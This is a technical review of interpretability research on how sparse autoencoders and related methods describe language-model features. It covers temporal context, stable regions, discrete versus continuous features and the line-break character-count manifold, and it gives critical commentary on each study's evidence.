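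Bricken and colleagues matched features between two transformers that differed only in their random seeds, and found that features with similar activations usually had similar effects on the token that actually came next. Their logit effects over all tokens could still differ widely. For a feature that responds to Arabic script, the activations in the two models had a correlation of 0.91, but the logit effects had a correlation of only 0.23. For a feature that fires on abbreviations of the journal name PLOS ONE, the activations correlated at 0.98 and the logit effects correlated negatively, although in both models the feature strongly raised the logit of the full stop that comes next in the citation. The disagreement was over small effects on tokens that were already very unlikely. In these models, then, describing features by their inputs and describing them by their effects pick out much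 the same features, and the choice between the two is mostly about which is easier to understand.

The update description is less accurate in deeper networks, because later layers transform what an early MLP writes, and no fixed list of favoured tokens captures its full effect. The description also can't explain everything about SAE features. Bricken and colleagues found close matches to their features, including a German detector, in earlier work on the residual stream, which is not the update of any one layer.

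It also doesn't show that features report changes in the text. The feature for "the" in machine learning text fires briefly, at each "the". But which of the hundreds of "the" features fires depends on the subject of the text, which may stay the same for thousands of tokens. The network needs access to that subject to write the right update.

### How much the context already contains

The token version needs a measure of how much of an activation is new. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana and colleagues took the activation $x_t$ at one position in many texts and tried to rebuild it from the activations of the $w$ tokens before it. They subtracted the average activation and found the mixture of earlier activations closest to $x_t$, which is its projection $c_t$ onto the space they span. They then calculated

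$$\text{variance explained} = \frac{\sum_d \text{var}(c_{t,d})}{\sum_d \text{var}(x_{t,d})}$$

where $d$ runs over the entries of the activation and the variance is across texts. With 500 tokens of context, the figure reached 80%. Some of that comes free. Gemma-2-2B, one of the two models they studied, has activations with 2,304 entries, and 500 unrelated directions would capture about 22% of a random activation in a space of that size. The rest reflects real overlap between a token's activation and its context.

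"Explained" is weaker than "predicted" here, because the method uses $x_t$ itself to choose the mixture. Suppose the earlier activations are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and the current one is (3, 4, 1). The best mixture is (3, 4, 0), which captures 25/26 of the squared length, or 96%, but the values 3 and 4 could not have been predicted from the earlier activations. The 80% figure shows that most of an activation lies along directions already found in earlier activations, but its strengths along those directions could still be new information.

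### Why adding up a penalty assumes independence

Lubana and colleagues prove that standard SAEs assume no overlap between activations and their context, though we might expect a method for finding features to use the overlap if it is this large. They interpret the SAE's loss probabilistically, as Olshausen and Field had also done for images.

Let $z_t$ be the list of feature strengths at token $t$, $D$ the dictionary and $R$ the sparsity penalty. Over a passage of $T$ tokens, the SAE minimises

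$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert x_t - D z_t \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(z_t)$$

Now suppose we wanted the most probable strengths given the activations. By Bayes' rule, and leaving out a constant, we would minimise

$$-\log P(x_1, \dots, x_T \mid z_1, \dots, z_T) \;-\; \log P(z_1, \dots, z_T)$$

The two expressions match term by term. The squared error is the first term if reconstruction errors are Gaussian noise. The penalty then has to be the second term, which describes how probable the strengths are before anyone looks at the activations. Undoing the logarithm turns the sum into a product:

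$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_t R(z_t)\Big) = \prod_t \exp\big(-\lambda R(z_t)\big)$$

If a joint probability splits into one factor per token, the tokens are independent. The factor is also the same at every token, so the strengths at token 5 and token 500 come from the same distribution.

For example, with an L1 penalty and $\lambda = 1$, the traces 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1, 0, 1, 0 of one feature over four tokens both get a weight of $e^{-2}$, about 0.14. The first would be more probable if we expected lasting states, and the second if we expected isolated events.

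The proof covers the four common designs, because each adds up its sparsity rule token by token:

| SAE | What the rule adds at each token |
|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | The total strength of the active units |
| JumpReLU | The number of active units |
| TopK | The squared difference between the number of active units and $K$, which has to be zero |
| BatchTopK | The difference between the number of active units and $K$, which has to average zero |

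BatchTopK fits a little less well than the others because its tokens share a limit on the total number of active units. Lubana and colleagues replace this shared limit with a penalty per active unit, which is the same for every token and applies to each one separately.

Under this assumption, an SAE can still detect a strong German signal at every token. But when the signal is weak or ambiguous, the SAE doesn't use the fact that the previous ten tokens were German.

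Lubana and colleagues also conclude that SAEs are built on the false assumption that the same number of features is active early and late in a text. To test this, they measured the dimension of the activations at each position. They took the activations at that position in many texts, scaled them to length 1, averaged the squared cosine between pairs, and divided 1 by the result. This gives $k$ if the activations are spread evenly over $k$ perpendicular directions. The measured dimension rose steadily with position, but stayed almost flat when the researchers shuffled the tokens within each text.

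That result clearly contradicts the idea that activations have the same distribution at every position, but it is weaker evidence about the number of active features. The measure would also equal $k$ if every activation contained a single feature drawn from a pool of $k$. Its rise could therefore mean that texts differ more from each other as they go on, even if no single activation contains more features.

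### Temporal Feature Analysis

Lubana and colleagues built an alternative that separates what the context supplies from what the current token adds. Temporal Feature Analysis models each activation as

$$x_t \approx D\,(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t})$$

where $z_{p,t}$ is the predictable code, $z_{n,t}$ is the novel code, and both use the same dictionary. It works in three steps:

1. An encoder converts the current activation and all the earlier ones into codes.
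2. An attention module compares the current code with the earlier ones and takes a weighted average of the earlier ones. This gives the predictable code.
3. The method subtracts $D z_{p,t}$ from the activation and passes the remainder through an ordinary TopK or BatchTopK encoder. This gives the novel code.

Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert x_t - D(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t}) \rVert^2 + \lambda R(z_{n,t})$$

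The sparsity rule applies only to the novel code, so the predictable code can use any number of units. The method now assumes independence over time only for the remainder. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that even this assumption may be false, since a surprise at one token could make another surprise more likely at the next.

A simplified version of the method shows how it treats the German passage. In this version, the predictable code is the average code over the previous two tokens, and the German feature has strength 1 whenever the text is German.

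| Token | German strength | Predictable part | Novel part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 (English) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 (first German token) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 42 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The same direction behaves like a change feature in one code and a state feature in the other. The real attention module is more flexible than this average, because when English returns at token 80, it could use the English tokens before token 40.

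Lubana and colleagues trained the method on a billion token activations from Gemma-2-2B. It reconstructed activations about as well as a BatchTopK SAE, but the contributions of its two codes depended heavily on how they were measured.

| Text | Variance explained, BatchTopK SAE | Variance explained, both codes | Predictable code's share of length | Variance explained, predictable code alone | Variance explained, novel code alone |
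|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 72% | 73% | 76% | 11% | 64% |
| Web pages | 79% | 79% | 80.5% | 17% | 66% |
| Computer code | 75% | 75% | 74% | 14% | 65% |

The predictable code supplies about three quarters of the reconstruction's length but explains little of the variance. This can happen because a constant component adds to length but not to variance. If one entry of an activation is always near 10 and another moves between −1 and 1, the first supplies nearly all the length and almost none of the variance.

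The predictable code's share of length measures something different from the 80% of variance that 500 tokens of context explained, although Lubana and colleagues describe the two figures as being in line. They also trained a version with only the predictable code, which explained between 29% and 40% of the variance. That range better indicates how much an attention module can recover from context when it has to average earlier tokens and can't fit 500 free weights to the answer.

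### Which part ordinary SAEs resemble

To compare SAEs with slow and fast signals, Lubana and colleagues treated the activations over a story as a set of waves along the sequence of tokens. The slow part is the lowest frequencies, up to a cutoff chosen so that they hold about half of the signal's energy, and the fast part is the rest. They measured how similar each pair of tokens was in each part and in each kind of code. They then compared each code's pattern of similarities with each part's using CKA, a measure that runs from 0 for unrelated patterns to 1 for identical ones.

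| Code | Match with the slow part | Match with the fast part |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| TopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Novel code | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Predictable code | 0.75 | 0.18 |

Ordinary SAEs are closer to the fast part, but not overwhelmingly. They match the slow part almost twice as well as the novel code does, so they mix fast and slow signals.

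A "fast" feature also need not mark a change like the one in the German example. When Lubana and colleagues grouped the tokens of a story by their SAE codes, each group mostly contained repeats of the same word. Instances of "and" were grouped together even when they came from different parts of the story. A feature for "and" varies quickly from token to token, but it indicates only that the word is present, and the word may be entirely expected.

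### Stories, ambiguous sentences and a map of words

Lubana and colleagues next asked whether the codes reflect the events in a story. They had GPT-5 write 50 short stories with abrupt changes of event and label where each event began and ended, then checked the labels by eye. If a code reflects events, two tokens from the same event should have more similar codes than two tokens from different events. The predictable code showed this pattern clearly. In the novel code and the SAE codes, similarity was generally low whether or not the tokens shared an event.

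This result is partly due to averaging. The predictable code for each token is an average over earlier tokens, so neighbouring tokens have mostly the same inputs and necessarily get similar codes. Luo and colleagues found a similar effect when they averaged the strengths of slow features. But averaging alone would blur the boundaries between events. The blocks are clear and line up with events, so the attention module must draw mainly on tokens from the current event, which suggests that the activations contain information about where events begin.

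The second test used garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards a wrong interpretation. In "The old man the boat", most people first read "man" as a noun, then realize that it is the verb and "the old" is its subject. GPT-5 wrote 50 such sentences and 50 unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". Lubana and colleagues averaged the codes separately over the subject, verb and object of each sentence, then compared the averages. The similarities between phrases were nearly the same in ambiguous and unambiguous sentences for the predictable code, but changed a lot for the SAEs and the novel code.

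Lubana and colleagues conclude that the predictable code captures the correct structure of the sentence, while SAEs encode the reading suggested by the misleading cue. The evidence for this is less convincing than the evidence for the stories. The model processes text from left to right, so its activation at "man" is the same whether the sentence continues with "the boat" or with "smiled". That activation can represent both readings, but it can't indicate which is correct. The unambiguous versions also use different words, which is enough to change a code that responds strongly to individual words. A code that responded only weakly to words would pass the test even if it didn't represent grammar.

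A third experiment tested whether the model uses what the codes contain. Lubana and colleagues placed nine ordinary words on a 3 × 3 grid and gave the model a 500-token list of words from a random walk between neighbouring squares. The grid was arbitrary, so the model could learn it only from the list. Its predictions came to follow the grid, and a plot of the predictable code showed the grid's shape clearly, while SAE codes and the novel code showed it only in part. They then replaced the last word's representation with that of another word, to see whether the predictions moved to the other word's neighbours. This worked for four of the nine words using the predictable code, for two of those four using the novel code, and for none using SAE codes.

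In conversations between a user and an assistant, the predictable code separated the two speakers, and its path from token to token was far smoother than the paths of the other codes. It scored about 2 on a measure of winding, while the others scored between 25 and 30. These scores come from codes flattened into two dimensions, which can distort distances, so the exact ratio means little.

### Do networks encode changes, or do SAEs select them?

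The SAE's features are more similar to the fast part of the activations than to the slow part, with scores of 0.54 and 0.35. The two parts hold about equal energy by design, so an unbiased summary of the activations should match both about equally well. The gap therefore suggests that the SAE favours the fast part, and it doesn't show that networks mainly encode changes, even if SAEs are our best tool for finding features. The predictable code shows that the slow signal was available to find, and the edits to the grid show that the model sometimes uses it.

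Lubana and colleagues argue that SAEs miss lasting structure, which is nearly the opposite of saying that networks encode changes. Their results support the view that many SAE features report changes, but suggest that the network's own features are a mixture of slow and fast signals. Context makes up the larger share of this mixture when measured by length, but novelty does when measured by variance.

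The novel code may account for more of the reconstruction in later layers. Most of the experiments used layers about halfway through a model, but at a layer 81% of the way through Llama-3.1-8B, the novel code came to account for most of the reconstruction during training. Lubana and colleagues suggest that late layers discard context they no longer need for the next token, and that the assumptions behind SAEs may be right there. This would fit the argument that features for "the" in final layers are easiest to understand as changes to the output.

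The takeover could also be a fault in training. The two codes compete to explain the same activation, and the novel code has an early advantage because reconstructing an activation is easier than predicting it. In successful runs, the predictable code catches up after an unstable period. In Llama's middle layer, the novel code often took over suddenly near the end of training, and switching the encoder from TopK to BatchTopK stopped this. Because changing the encoder can reverse the outcome in one layer, the outcome in another layer is only tentative evidence about what the network represents there.

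### A division imposed in advance

Luo and colleagues object that methods like this one fix in advance how features should relate to time, so the results partly reflect the experimenter's expectations. Their Persistent SAEs instead learn the timescales during training.

The objection applies more directly to the Temporal SAEs of Bhalla and colleagues, whose high-level group is fixed before training. In Temporal Feature Analysis, any unit can appear in either code. After training, about 2,000 units mostly served the predictable code and about 8,000 mostly served the novel one, without having been assigned to either. The method does fix in advance that there are exactly two parts, one of them an average of the past. Persistent SAEs also build in an assumption, that each feature's past activity can only fade at a constant rate, but a feature for "inside a quotation" should stay at full strength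 until the quotation ends.

Luo and colleagues also compared the cost of the two methods, using dictionaries of 16,384 units.

| | Temporal Feature Analysis | Persistent SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters added to a standard SAE | About 1.07 billion | 16,384 |
| Total size relative to a standard SAE | 43 times on Pythia-160M, 15 times on Gemma-2-2B | Almost unchanged |
| Variance explained, Pythia-160M | 91% | 93% |
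| Variance explained, Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 73% |
| Variance explained using the 20 largest contributions, Gemma-2-2B | 29% | 69% |

The parameter counts differ because the attention module works with codes of 16,384 entries. Four square matrices of that width alone contain 1.07 billion numbers, whereas a Persistent SAE adds one number per feature. The last row reflects how many units each method uses. On Gemma-2-2B, the two codes of Temporal Feature Analysis together averaged about 3,700 active units per token, so examining 20 of them reveals little about the full codes.

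The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Temporal Feature Analysis. Luo and colleagues trained both methods on about 500 million activations, half as many as Lubana and colleagues used when their method matched a BatchTopK SAE on the same model. The attention module may also be much larger than it needs to be. The predictable code uses thousands of units, but its variation is concentrated in roughly 20 to 30 directions, compared with about 400 for the novel code. Lubana and colleagues got similar reconstructions after shrinking the module's internal dimensions.

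## Whether features mark sharp boundaries or points on continuous curves

Ordinary text provides no activations between one token and the next. To test whether a feature has a sharp boundary, researchers have to create intermediate activations by blending existing ones, or study a quantity that real text varies in small steps, such as the number of characters on a line. They have mostly found boundaries when blending activations and continuous curves when tracking such quantities.

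### Blending two activations

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, tried blending in language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took two prompts, A and B, and recorded the last token's activation after the first layer. They then ran the model on prompt A but replaced its activation $h_A$ with a blend $h(\alpha)$ of the two, using 50 values of $\alpha$ from 0 (all A) to 1 (all B). For each blend, they measured how far the output of the last layer had moved:

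$$d(\alpha) = \lVert F(h_A) - F(h(\alpha)) \rVert$$

Here $F$ stands for the rest of the model. Dividing by $d(1)$ makes every curve end at 1, so curves from different prompts can be plotted on the same graph.

In one pair, the prompts were "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". The model's top prediction is "quiet" after the first and "a" after the second. As the blend moved from the first prompt to the second, the output barely changed, then changed sharply, then barely changed again. The gap between the model's scores for "quiet" and "a" followed the same pattern, so the jump affects which word the model predicts. For two prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the change was nearly linear.

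Janiak and colleagues conclude that the residual stream contains stable regions, within which the output hardly changes, and that similar prompts share a region while prompts with different meanings lie in different ones. The straight curves for similar prompts are weak evidence that they share a region, because untrained models, which have no stable regions, also give nearly straight curves.

The jump also appeared in the typical curve across 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages, mostly from English books. That curve was steeper in larger models in both the OLMo and Qwen2 families. It also steepened during training, though the steepening levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model than in the 7-billion one. To see the regions directly, the researchers took a flat slice of activation space through three activations and coloured each point by which of the three activations'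 outputs its own output most resembled. The colours blended smoothly before training, but afterwards they formed solid patches with narrow borders. In some slices, a patch seemed to have split in two during training. GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models gave similar results, but Gemma models did not, and the paper doesn't explain why.

A transformer's output is a continuous function of its activations, so it never jumps. But it can change steeply, because the small effects of many layers can add up. Suppose each layer changes a number $x$ between 0 and 1 to $3x^2 - 2x^3$, which keeps 0, ½ and 1 fixed and moves every other value slightly towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. After enough layers, two values just either side of ½ end up close to 0 and 1.

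| Starting value | After 1 layer | After 3 layers | After 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The five layers here together produce a nearly sharp boundary, although no single layer has one. If real models work like this, replacing the activation later in the network should give a smoother curve, since fewer layers remain. Janiak and colleagues saw this in Qwen2-1.5B, where replacing the activation after layer 7 gave smoother curves than after layer 1, though still with a clear jump. Untrained models with the same number of layers don't show the effect, so depth alone can't be the cause.

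More recent work supports the idea that layers pull activations towards particular places. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) followed simple curves of activations through a model's layers and found a cluster of separate "attracting basins", regions that draw in nearby activations. Activations from real text lay in these basins, unlike artificial activations with similar statistics. The study also found basins along steering directions, which researchers add to an activation to change what the model writes. When it steered a model from one language to another, adjusting the steering strength to move the activation into a new basin made words in the target language significantly more likely than using a fixed strength did.

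This suggests that a German feature could have the kind of boundary described in the first section. Later layers might correct a slight push towards German, such as one caused by a German surname in an English sentence. A push large enough to reach another basin would change the language of the output.

### Stable regions and linear pieces

Networks also have boundaries on a much finer scale. In a network made only of ReLU units and linear steps, the output is a linear function of the input as long as no unit switches on or off. Each pattern of on and off units therefore has its own flat-sided region of input space, called a polytope. Moving from one polytope to the next changes the slope of the output, but the output itself doesn't jump.

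Stable regions appear to be much larger than polytopes, which matters because polytopes have so many boundaries that crossing one tells us very little. Janiak and colleagues counted the gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B that had opposite signs at the two ends of a blend. (Gates in this model play a similar role to ReLU units, but they switch gradually, so the model is only roughly linear within each polytope.) Hundreds or thousands of gates changed sign during a blend that seemed to cross just one boundary between stable regions. The true number of polytopes crossed must be higher, because the count leaves out all earlier layers and any gate that switched and then switched back. This evidence is indirect, since the researchers did not measure the size of the stable regions themselves.

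It is less clear that the boundaries belong to features. After one layer, the last token's activation probably still depends heavily on which token it is, and tokens are discrete. No training text contains a word halfway between "very" and "in", so models were never trained to respond gradually to one. A boundary between two words is therefore less surprising than one within a quantity like temperature, which has meaningful intermediate values. In the pairs of unrelated passages, the later layers could still use information from the earlier tokens of passage A, so even $\alpha = 1$ was not a complete switch to passage B.

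### Striped features in a model of 3D shapes

Position in space has meaningful intermediate values, yet *Features Emerge as Discrete States* (Miao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports discrete features for it. The paper studies Dora-VAE, a network that compresses a 3D object and rebuilds it. Dora-VAE represents each object with 4,096 activations, one for each point sampled from it, and each activation consists of 64 numbers. The researchers trained an SAE on the activations for 53,000 objects. It had 512 features, with an average of eight active at a time.

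Three features, one per axis, would be enough to give a point's position, but most features were active in stripes. A feature might be active for all points within a certain band of heights and inactive above and below it, and some features covered several bands.

To find out what the features do, Miao and colleagues removed them gradually. They subtracted a fraction $t$ of one feature from all of an object's activations, rebuilt the object and measured the squared error, for $t$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. With 16 features per object, this came to 848,000 ablations. The error typically followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The features with the largest total effect had the sharpest curves.

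The rebuilt objects changed abruptly too. When the researchers removed a feature for points near one end of an axis, parts of the shape faded from that end and appeared elsewhere, without moving through the space in between. When they replaced a feature for one band of heights with a feature for another, a cobblestone path rose to the new height and kept its shape.

Miao and colleagues conclude that the features behave like discrete states, each either on or off, with a rapid transition between. They suggest that training produces this pattern because the update to a feature's direction is proportional to the feature's strength. For example, if a feature's strength at first increases smoothly from left to right, points on the far right activate it most and so influence its direction most. Over time, the feature might come to represent only those points. This conjecture is reasonable, but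 the experiments can't confirm it because they don't follow the network during training.

The S-shaped curves are also weaker evidence than they look. Squared error exaggerates the slow start. If the output moved steadily away from the original as $t$ increased, the error would grow as $t^2$, reaching only 1% of its final value at $t = 0.1$ and 25% at $t = 0.5$. Squaring can't explain why the curves flatten at the end, but the network's output might, because the decoder predicts which locations are inside the object, so a piece of surface tends to be either present or absent. The curves therefore show how the decoder responds when an activation moves along an SAE direction, not how the network arranges positions.

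For ablations with a large effect, the error reached its halfway mark near $t = 0.5$, but for those with a small effect, it did so earlier for some features and later for others. Miao and colleagues speculate that the network shifts the interference caused by superposition onto whichever features matter least for the current object. They found that the size of a feature's effect explained the pattern better than its average strength or how often it was active.

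### Counting characters on a line

The most detailed evidence for curves comes from the task of predicting line breaks in text wrapped at a fixed width. A model has to compute how many characters are on the current line, how wide the lines are and how long the next word is, because its input contains none of these numbers. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the lines are 50 characters wide and the current one has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so it doesn't fit and the model should predict a line break.

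Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In a crosscoder with 10 million features, they found ten whose strength varied smoothly with the number of characters so far. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. Together the ten covered counts from 1 to 150, and those for higher counts had wider ranges. Two were active at once for most counts.

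Such features are points along a continuous curve, which researchers call a feature manifold, although they look like the stripes in the 3D model. (A manifold can also be a surface, or have more dimensions.) When the researchers averaged the model's activations at each of the 150 counts, the averages formed a smooth, twisting curve, and six dimensions held 95% of their variance. Rebuilding the curve from the ten features alone gave a close match, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. We can work out roughly where on the curve an activation is from the strengths of its two active features.

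A linear probe can predict the count very well ($R^2 = 0.985$), but keeping 150 counts far enough apart on a straight line would require an enormous activation for the largest count. Giving each count its own dimension would avoid that problem but take 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable without needing such large activations or so many dimensions.

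The curve also makes it easier to detect the end of a line. The token for a line break represents the width of the previous line on a similar curve. An attention head scores earlier tokens by taking their dot products with the current token, and it takes the most information from those that score highest. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate one curve relative to the other, so that the score is highest when the count is slightly below the line width.

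A circle gives a simplified version. Represent a count $i$ by the point at angle $\omega i$, and a line width $k$ by the point at angle $\omega k$. If the head first rotates the count forward by $\varepsilon$ characters, the dot product is

$$\cos\big(\omega\,(k - i - \varepsilon)\big)$$

which is largest when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain. The table uses 2 degrees per character and $\varepsilon = 5$. For comparison, it includes the dot product that would result if the model represented both numbers on a straight line.

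| Characters so far | Line width | Characters left | Product on a straight line | Product on the circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 40 | 500 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 50 | 8 | 2,100 | 0.99 |
| 42 | 100 | 58 | 4,200 | −0.28 |
| 95 | 100 | 5 | 9,500 | 1.00 |

On the circle, the product is high near the end of a line of text of any width. On a straight line, the product is twice as high with 58 characters left as with 8, so it is useless for signaling that the line of text is about to end.

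One such head isn't precise enough on its own, since a single head in Haiku gave similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. The model therefore uses several heads with different offsets, and their sum distinguishes all the values it needs. Late in the network, the number of characters left and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91.

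The features in this part of the network are closer to on-or-off. Some are active only if the next word would overrun the line, and others only if it would barely fit. The same computation thus starts with a smooth count and ends with something like a sharp boundary, so finding one in a network is not evidence against the other.

### Changing the count

The curve could be a by-product that the model doesn't use, so Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the count affects predictions. When they deleted the dimensions that contain the curve, the model's loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. In the example with 42 characters, they then replaced the count in the model's activations with other values by subtracting the average activation for the true count and adding the average for another. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they edited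 only the six dimensions.

The researchers also used these findings to interfere with the model's prediction. Some attention heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary text, without changing the line's length, drew these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. The researchers compare this to a visual illusion in which a line's surroundings make it look longer or shorter than it is.

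The researchers inserted 180 different two-character strings to test whether any odd characters would disrupt the prediction of a line break. Most changed the probability of a line break only moderately from its starting value of 0.79, and a line break usually remained the top prediction. The few strings that badly disrupted the prediction mostly came from computer code, and strings that diverted the heads' attention more tended to disrupt it more. This is good evidence for the account of the heads, because that account led to a specific prediction about an input the researchers had not yet tried.

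### Other models and other quantities

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated parts of the study on open-weight models. GPT-2 models predicted between 12% and 20% of line breaks, while Gemma-2 models predicted 71% to 78%. Model size isn't the main reason for the gap, since Pythia-410M predicted 64% and the much larger GPT-2-XL only 20%. T-Tech suggests the difference comes from how much wrapped text the models saw in training.

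The models that did well also had smooth curves. In these models, three dimensions accounted for at least 94% of the variance among the average activations, compared with 79% in GPT-2. SAE features in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B again had hill-shaped responses. One peaked near the 62nd character, for example, and the peaks of the top 20 features were spread over almost the whole line. GPT-2's features followed this pattern less closely.

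T-Tech wrapped every line at 150 characters. In several models, the curve made one full turn about every 155 positions, which is close to the length of one line. Because T-Tech used only one line width, we can't tell whether these models represent the number of characters or the fraction of the line that is full. The Haiku study used widths from 15 to 150 and intervened on the count, which T-Tech did not.

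In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for similar curves for other ordered quantities in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B.

| Quantity | Best probe score on new text | Dimensions for 90% of the variance among averages |
|---|---|---|
| Column in a table | 98–100% | 1 |
| Depth of nested brackets | 53–57% | 1 |
| Indentation of code | 94–95% | 2–3 |
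| Row in a table | 75–82% | 1–4 |
| Size of a number, in powers of ten | $R^2$ of 0.54–0.69 | 4–5, in no clear order |

The pattern fails most clearly for the size of numbers. A probe could partly recover size, but the averages did not follow an orderly path, and none of the top SAE features rose or fell steadily with size. Many quantities have a natural order that a network doesn't represent as a simple curve.

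The result for brackets is less convincing than the table suggests. In Gemma-2-2B, the average activations for depths 2 to 10 pointed in nearly the same direction, and the average for depth 0 pointed in a different one. One dimension would then capture most of the variance even if the model represented little more than whether a token was inside any brackets. Some features peaked at particular depths, which is better evidence for a curve. But the probe was almost perfect on its training text and much worse on new text, so it had probably learned shortcuts.

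Bassi and Tomar propose that clean curves appear when the token itself determines the quantity, and messier shapes when the model must combine information from several positions. The character count in Haiku doesn't fit this explanation, because it depends on every token since the last line break yet lies on one of the cleanest curves found so far. How often the model needs the quantity, and how precisely, might matter more. Predicting a line break requires an accurate count, but predicting the word after a number rarely depends on the number's exact order of magnitude.

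Bassi and Tomar also found several features that ranked highly for more than one quantity. These were mostly detectors for the value zero, which they interpret as marking the beginning of a structure. In this respect the detectors resemble change features, even though Bassi and Tomar were looking for features that measure position.

Replacing the three main directions for a quantity with those of another value made the probes far less accurate, while replacing random directions had little effect. The information is therefore concentrated in those directions. Unlike the interventions on Haiku, this test doesn't show that the models use the information, because it didn't measure their predictions.

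### How a sparse code divides a curve

Lubana and colleagues give a mathematical reason why smooth quantities can produce features that look discrete. Suppose an SAE can use $K$ features at a time, and the activations near some point vary in $m$ independent directions. As long as the same $K$ features stay active, the SAE's reconstructions lie in a flat space of at most $K$ dimensions. If $m$ is larger than $K$, that space can't match all the nearby activations, so an SAE that reconstructs them accurately must switch to different features somewhere nearby. Lubana and colleagues call this support switching.

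They also state the result for budgets equal to the local dimension, but their proof covers only smaller budgets. When $K = m$, whether the SAE must switch features depends on whether the activations curve. A straight line has one dimension, and a single feature can follow its whole length. On a curve, a budget of one forces the SAE to switch, because a single feature can only produce points along a straight line. The result also doesn't determine how close together the switches must be. If more error is allowed, an SAE can use the same features over a longer stretch.

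A larger budget doesn't guarantee that the SAE will stop switching, because the loss may favour it anyway. Take a circle of radius 1. Two features are enough to reconstruct every point on it with no switching, if the SAE also uses a fixed offset:

$$(\cos\theta, \sin\theta) = (-1,-1) + (1+\cos\theta)\,(1,0) + (1+\sin\theta)\,(0,1)$$

Neither strength is ever negative, so this is a valid solution. The alternative is to space several directions evenly around the circle and use the two nearest to each point. Both reconstruct the circle perfectly, but an L1 penalty increases with the total strength of the active features.

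| Dictionary | Average total strength |
|---|---|
| 2 directions and an offset | 2.00 |
| 4 directions, 90° apart | 1.27 |
| 8 directions, 45° apart | 1.05 |
| 16 directions, 22.5° apart | 1.01 |

The penalty therefore rewards dividing the circle among more features, though each additional feature reduces the penalty by less. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs on a circle and also found that they could slightly lower their loss by covering the circle with more features, each active less often. Since the circle has no boundaries, the divisions came entirely from the SAEs.

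SAEs also divide curves among many features in language models. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five kinds of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B, with budgets of 64 to 256 active features. Each feature responded to part of a curve and overlapped a good deal with others. None of the SAEs learned the more compact solution that is possible in principle, in which the same few features are active along the whole curve for a quantity such as the year. Instead, some features were active once every ten years, following the last digit, and others indicated the decade. We need to look at these features as a group to interpret any one of them, because a feature that peaks every ten years means little until we see that others peak in the years between.

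In a test on artificial shapes with a known right answer, the result depended on how many features the SAE could activate at once. With about four active, the SAE came closest to giving each shape a small, fixed group of features. With fewer, it broke the shapes up, and with more, it spread each one over many redundant features.

### What this means for the 3D shapes

A point's position varies in three directions, fewer than the average of eight active features in the 3D study. If only position varied, the SAE would not have to switch features between nearby points. But Miao and colleagues also found features for edges, smoothness and the direction a surface faces. Another SAE, with an average of 16 active features, had a relative error of 0.187 compared with 0.355 for the first, so eight features had left out a good deal. The activations probably vary in more than eight ways, so the SAE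 likely had to switch features. The mathematical result doesn't strictly apply, because it assumes a low error and 0.355 isn't low. Still, the SAE could well have produced the stripes from a smooth representation of position.

Comparisons between SAEs also provide evidence against fixed boundaries in the network. Miao and colleagues trained ten SAEs for each setting on different parts of the data and measured how similar their features were. The average similarity was 0.42 with 256 features, 0.30 with 512 and 0.21 with 1,024. They suspect this is because there are many ways to divide space. If the network had divided space into definite bands, we would expect different SAEs to agree more about where the bands are.

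Features can divide a smooth quantity in a stable, non-arbitrary way even when the quantity has no boundaries. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the character count in much the same way, although some features also split according to line width. They suggest that the start of the line is a natural anchor and that the other ranges follow from it.

The 3D study could settle the matter by averaging the activations at each height without an SAE, following the line-breaking study's approach. This would show whether the averages form a continuous curve or separate clusters.

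### Evidence without an SAE

The stable regions can't be a product of SAEs, since the blending experiment didn't use one. The curve for character counts can't be either, since it appears in simple averages of the activations and the researchers could edit it directly. SAE features did help them find the curve, after they had tried to do without features and made little progress. Bhalla and colleagues found similar evidence in Llama-3.1-8B. Average activations for days, ages, temperatures and colours formed smooth shapes, and moving an activation from one average towards the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the model's predictions smoothly.

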